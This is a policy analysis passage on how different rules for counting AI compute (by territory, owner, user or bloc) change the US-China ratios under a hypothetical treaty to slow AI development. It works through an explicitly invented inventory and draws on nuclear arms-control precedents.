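Chips are easier to hide than missile silos, but a ratio can tolerate more hidden chips than a universal limit can. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If China declared 2 million H100-equivalents and hid another 10,000, a declared ratio of 5:1 would actually be 4.98:1, a negligible difference. Under a universal limit, the same 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. A ratio is therefore easier to verify, but it would do much less to prevent superintelligence.

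Better methods cause trouble for both. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is below the level at which the draft's monitoring starts, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training. A ratio could still work after the same progress if both countries learned of it. But if one of them kept a threefold improvement secret, equal numbers of chips would give it the equivalent of a 3:1 lead. Soviet and American negotiators faced a milder version of this problem when new missiles carried more warheads.

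A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement took the objection further. He thought someone would probably publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted the law to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow this kind of progress. One author was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared, but warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This is the variant of Plan A closest to a compute treaty, and governments would have to divide whatever supply it allowed.

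### China and second place

A universal limit can look equal and still preserve an American lead. Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower AI research because its real advantage is several years' worth of compute, while its research lead is only a few months. A Chinese official could read the same argument as a reason to refuse. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

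Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, arguing that China is losing the race and that an enforced tie would suit China. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself as losing. He estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries. The plan's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't think a few months mattered, but added that the United States would then have more reason to.

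The two views are compatible if "a tie" means something different in each. China might welcome equal limits on models and still reject a permanent ninefold gap in chips. It would then probably ask for a faster rate of growth than the United States, or for a ratio that narrowed over time. Negotiators would need the counting rules that these proposals leave out. The American threat to cut off chips also depends on third countries. It would put much less pressure on China if Chinese companies could keep renting chips in Malaysia or Norway, so Washington would need help from governments that are not part of the talks.

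## One inventory counted under five rules

Before agreeing to a compute ratio, two governments would want to know how much the counting rule changes it. They can't learn this from public data, because no one seems to have published an inventory that records the location, owner and user of the same chips. An invented inventory can show the effect if it roughly resembles the real distribution of chips.

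### World compute by location, owner and user

Most published shares by location come from Epoch AI, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Rhodium Group and Phillips-Robins and colleagues give almost the same shares for 2025, but both cite Epoch, so they are not independent evidence. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. Epoch has since traced chips through customs records, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

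The American lead looks much larger when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% excludes other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, and the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

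| Measure | Date | United States | China | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of GPU clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5:1 |
| Destination of chips since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7:1 |
| Owner (five largest American companies only) | End of 2025 | 71% | Just over 5% | Almost 14:1 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in dates and coverage, not from the counting rule. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Using the higher total, the median estimate of smuggled chips would add about three percentage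 points to China's 5% share.

China's own figures would give negotiators another number to dispute. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a forecast of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, based on an official count of 788 that June. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. At the H100's speed, the forecast equals about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million.

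No comparable figures seem to exist for national shares by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers, which by its median estimates used a total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than a third of the world total. The estimates are rough, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

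### An invented inventory of 100 units

The inventory below is invented, but its shares by location are close to those in Epoch's customs data. One unit is 1% of world compute, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. "Elsewhere" means countries such as Malaysia that belong to neither side.

| Owner and user | United States | Allied states | Gulf | China | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
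| American-owned, American-used | 70 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Owned and used locally | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese-owned, Chinese-used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| American-owned, rented to Chinese companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 100 |

Four of the five counting rules give a definite ratio. The bloc rule used here counts units by owner, then adds the five locally owned units in allied states and the Gulf to the American total.

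| Counting rule | United States | China | Neither | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 70 | 12 | 18 | 5.8:1 |
| Owner | 82 | 13 | 5 | 6.3:1 |
| User | 80 | 15 | 5 | 5.3:1 |
| Bloc | 87 | 13 | 0 | 6.7:1 |

The differences are modest because the American lead at home is so large. If the count of 12 units in China left out 3 units of smuggled chips, adding them would lower the territorial ratio from 5.8:1 to 4.7:1. Switching from territory to any of the other three rules would change the ratio less. At today's totals, better measurement of China's stock would matter more than the choice of rule.

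The fifth rule, which counts chips toward any state that could switch them off or seize them, gives no single figure. Washington could give orders to the American owners of 82 units and Beijing to the Chinese owners of 13. Host governments outside the two countries could cut the power to 18 units, of which 13 belong to American or Chinese companies. The powers therefore add up to

82 + 13 + 18 = 113 units

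in a world that has 100. Counting only chips a government could seize on its own soil gives 70:12, the territorial ratio. Counting only chips whose owners it could command gives 82:13, the owner ratio. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it operates is enough to establish government control. Some powers also work slowly, so inspectors would have to decide how much damage a government must be able to do, and how quickly, before the chips count as its own.

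### Parity at 15 units

Suppose a treaty limits each country to 15 units on its own territory and does not limit capacity elsewhere. China would build 3 more units to reach the limit, and American companies would shut down 55, or about 11 million H100-equivalents. No American government would readily agree to that, but parity requires either such a cut or a very large Chinese expansion.

| Count | United States | China | US-China ratio |
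|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, as the treaty counts | 15 | 15 | 1:1 |
| User | 15 + 8 + 2 = 25 | 15 + 1 + 2 = 18 | 1.4:1 |
| Owner | 15 + 8 + 2 + 2 = 27 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 1.7:1 |
| User, plus local units in allied states and the Gulf | 25 + 5 = 30 | 18 | 1.7:1 |

Both countries would fully comply, yet American companies could use 39% more compute than Chinese ones. A Chinese negotiator who counted Germany and the Emirates on the American side would put the American lead at 67%. Washington could fairly answer that the five local units belong to other governments and companies, but that answer doesn't apply to the 10 units American companies use abroad.

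National totals also leave out how each country divides its compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and describes a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project. Under the treaty, that would be 10 of the 15 units in China. If five American companies divided their 25 units equally, each would have 5, half as much as the largest Chinese project. American critics could therefore call the same treaty unfair to the United States.

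### Why lower ceilings make outside capacity matter more

Capacity abroad made little difference when the United States had 70 units at home, but it is large next to a ceiling of 15. If L is the limit on each country's territory and both countries fill it, the ratios are

by user: (L + 10) / (L + 3)

with the five local units added: (L + 15) / (L + 3)

| Limit at home | By user | With allied and Gulf units added |
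|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.10:1 | 1.16:1 |
| 30 | 1.21:1 | 1.36:1 |
| 15 | 1.39:1 | 1.67:1 |
| 5 | 1.88:1 | 2.5:1 |

The American lead is always 7 units in the second column and 12 in the third, so it grows as a proportion only because the totals shrink. Two governments could therefore sign a generous limit without mentioning third countries, then find that they had to agree on how to count those countries' compute before they could lower the limit.

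The nuclear talks show a similar increase. In the Soviet statement of 1972, British and French submarine launchers made up 144 of the Western total of 800, or 18%. In the Soviet formula for the INF talks, British and French weapons made up 255 of the 300 allowed, or 85%. The lower ceiling explains less than half of this rise, since 144 launchers would have been 48% of 300. The rest came from adding aircraft and land-based missiles to the allied count. Beijing could likewise raise the share of outside capacity by asking for a lower limit or by counting more kinds of foreign data center.

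If China applied the INF formula to the inventory, one ceiling of 15 would cover the whole American side, including sites its companies use abroad:

15 − 10 − 5 = 0 units left for the United States itself

The United States would have to close every AI data center at home, or get its companies and other governments to close theirs abroad, and it would surely refuse.

### A larger allowance for China

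Compensation would fix the imbalance most directly. By user, American companies have 25 units under the treaty and Chinese companies use 3 outside China, so China would need

25 − 3 = 22 units at home

China's allowance would be 22 units, 7 more than the American one. Counting by owner would raise it to 26, and adding the five local units would bring the two totals to 27 and 31. The same principle of compensation therefore justifies anything from 7 to 16 extra units. As in the INF talks, agreeing to compensate would start another argument about what to count.

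China would also have trouble using the allowance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Growing from 12 units to 22 would take 2 million H100-equivalents. American companies would be shutting down more than five times that many, so enough hardware would exist, but Washington would have to let China buy it.

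Opponents in Washington can reuse their arguments from the dispute over selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting 3 million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor". Congress objected in 1972 to a treaty that let the Soviet Union have more missiles, and it would now see a limit of 22 for China and 15 for the United States.

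### A reopener if outside capacity grows

A reopener would leave the limits equal at first and let a party raise its own if the other side's outside capacity grew. Suppose that all capacity outside the two countries doubles in a year. That is slower than recent growth, since total installed capacity has risen about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The totals by user, including the local units on the American side, would be:

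| | American side | China | American lead | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 15 + 15 = 30 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 12 | 48 |
| After doubling, no reopener | 15 + 30 = 45 | 15 + 6 = 21 | 24 | 66 |
| After doubling, both sides use a reopener | 18 + 30 = 48 | 30 + 6 = 36 | 12 | 84 |

The reopener stops the lead from growing but doesn't remove the lead that existed when the treaty was signed. It also lets the combined total rise by 75% in a year, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to slow AI development. China would be allowed 30 units at home, twice its original limit.

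The parties would almost certainly need the reopener. Europe 2031 forecasts 373 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, with about 11%, or 41 gigawatts, outside the United States, China and Europe. That is more than the roughly 30 gigawatts the whole world had at the start of 2026. Rhodium Group counts nearly 20 gigawatts announced in India since 2025. Under a bloc rule that put India on the American side, each Indian data center would raise China's allowance.

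The choice of unit would affect when the reopener applied. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured by processing speed grew 2.6 times. A trigger set in H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

American officials would object that foreign governments' decisions could raise China's limit. The foreign governments would also object, because Washington would have a new reason to discourage them from building. Beijing would want the count to include local companies' chips, while Washington would probably accept only chips used by American companies.

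### Separate limits by owner and by territory

The adapted CFE treaty combined national and territorial ceilings, and a compute treaty could do the same. Each country could have up to 15 units on its territory, and its companies could own up to 20 worldwide. American companies would own 27 units under the territorial limit alone, so the ownership limit would force them to sell or close 7 of their 12 units abroad. Chinese companies would own 16 and could add 4 outside China. Each country's companies could then own 20 units, and the treaty would not require compensation or a list of allies.

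The count by user would depend on which 7 units the Americans gave up. If they closed the 2 they rented to Chinese companies and 5 of their own, it would be 20:16. If they kept the rentals and gave up 7 of their own, it would be 18:18, so they would have an obvious reason to drop the Chinese customers first. The Americans could also rent the 5 local units, so the treaty would need either a third limit, on use, or a non-circumvention clause that covered leases.

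American cloud companies would object to losing more than half of their foreign capacity on top of 55 units at home. Their customers could reasonably object too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many countries have privacy or data laws that require some computing to take place within their borders, so a European hospital could not always move its work to Texas when a local site closed. European governments might welcome more room for their own cloud companies, but those companies would need time to replace the lost capacity.

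An owner limit would also depend on identifying the owner. Megaspeed, a company under investigation in Singapore, has reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. If each is as fast as an H100, they amount to about two-thirds of a unit, which is most of what the inventory assigns to Chinese owners outside China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald says it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is unclear enough that Kondi (2026) made it one of the main subjects of *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the American research group C4ADS based on trade and company records.

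### A ban on moving capacity abroad

A territorial limit would achieve very little without some restriction on moving chips. Instead of shutting down 55 units, American companies could ship them to Canada. Each country would still have 15 units on its territory, but the count by user would be 80:18 and the count by owner 82:16. A ban on moving capacity abroad would prevent this without affecting either side's existing foreign sites, so the ratio by user would be 25:18.

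The ban would also have to cover new chips. Otherwise an American company could have TSMC's chips sent straight from Taiwan to a new data center in Johor without moving anything out of the United States. A ban that covered new capacity abroad would freeze each country's foreign compute at its current level. With an allowance of 22 units for China, this freeze would produce equality by user, at 25:25, and maintain it without a reopener, though local companies' chips would stay outside the count.

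A freeze would contradict the American AI Exports Program. Rhodium Group sees a chance for the United States to establish itself in foreign markets while Chinese cloud companies lack the chips to compete, probably until 2030. Washington would give up that chance. Beijing would give up less at first, but it would lose the right to expand abroad just as its companies became able to. The Emirates and Malaysia, which would have had no vote on the freeze, would object more strongly than either government.

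Checking compliance with the ban would mean finding chips as well as counting them. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown's CSET, examines technical ways to verify where chips are, an approach American policymakers increasingly favor for enforcing export controls.

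Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the total would be more than 2 units. That is about 3% of the 70 units now in the United States, but under a limit of 15 units it would be a violation of about 15%.
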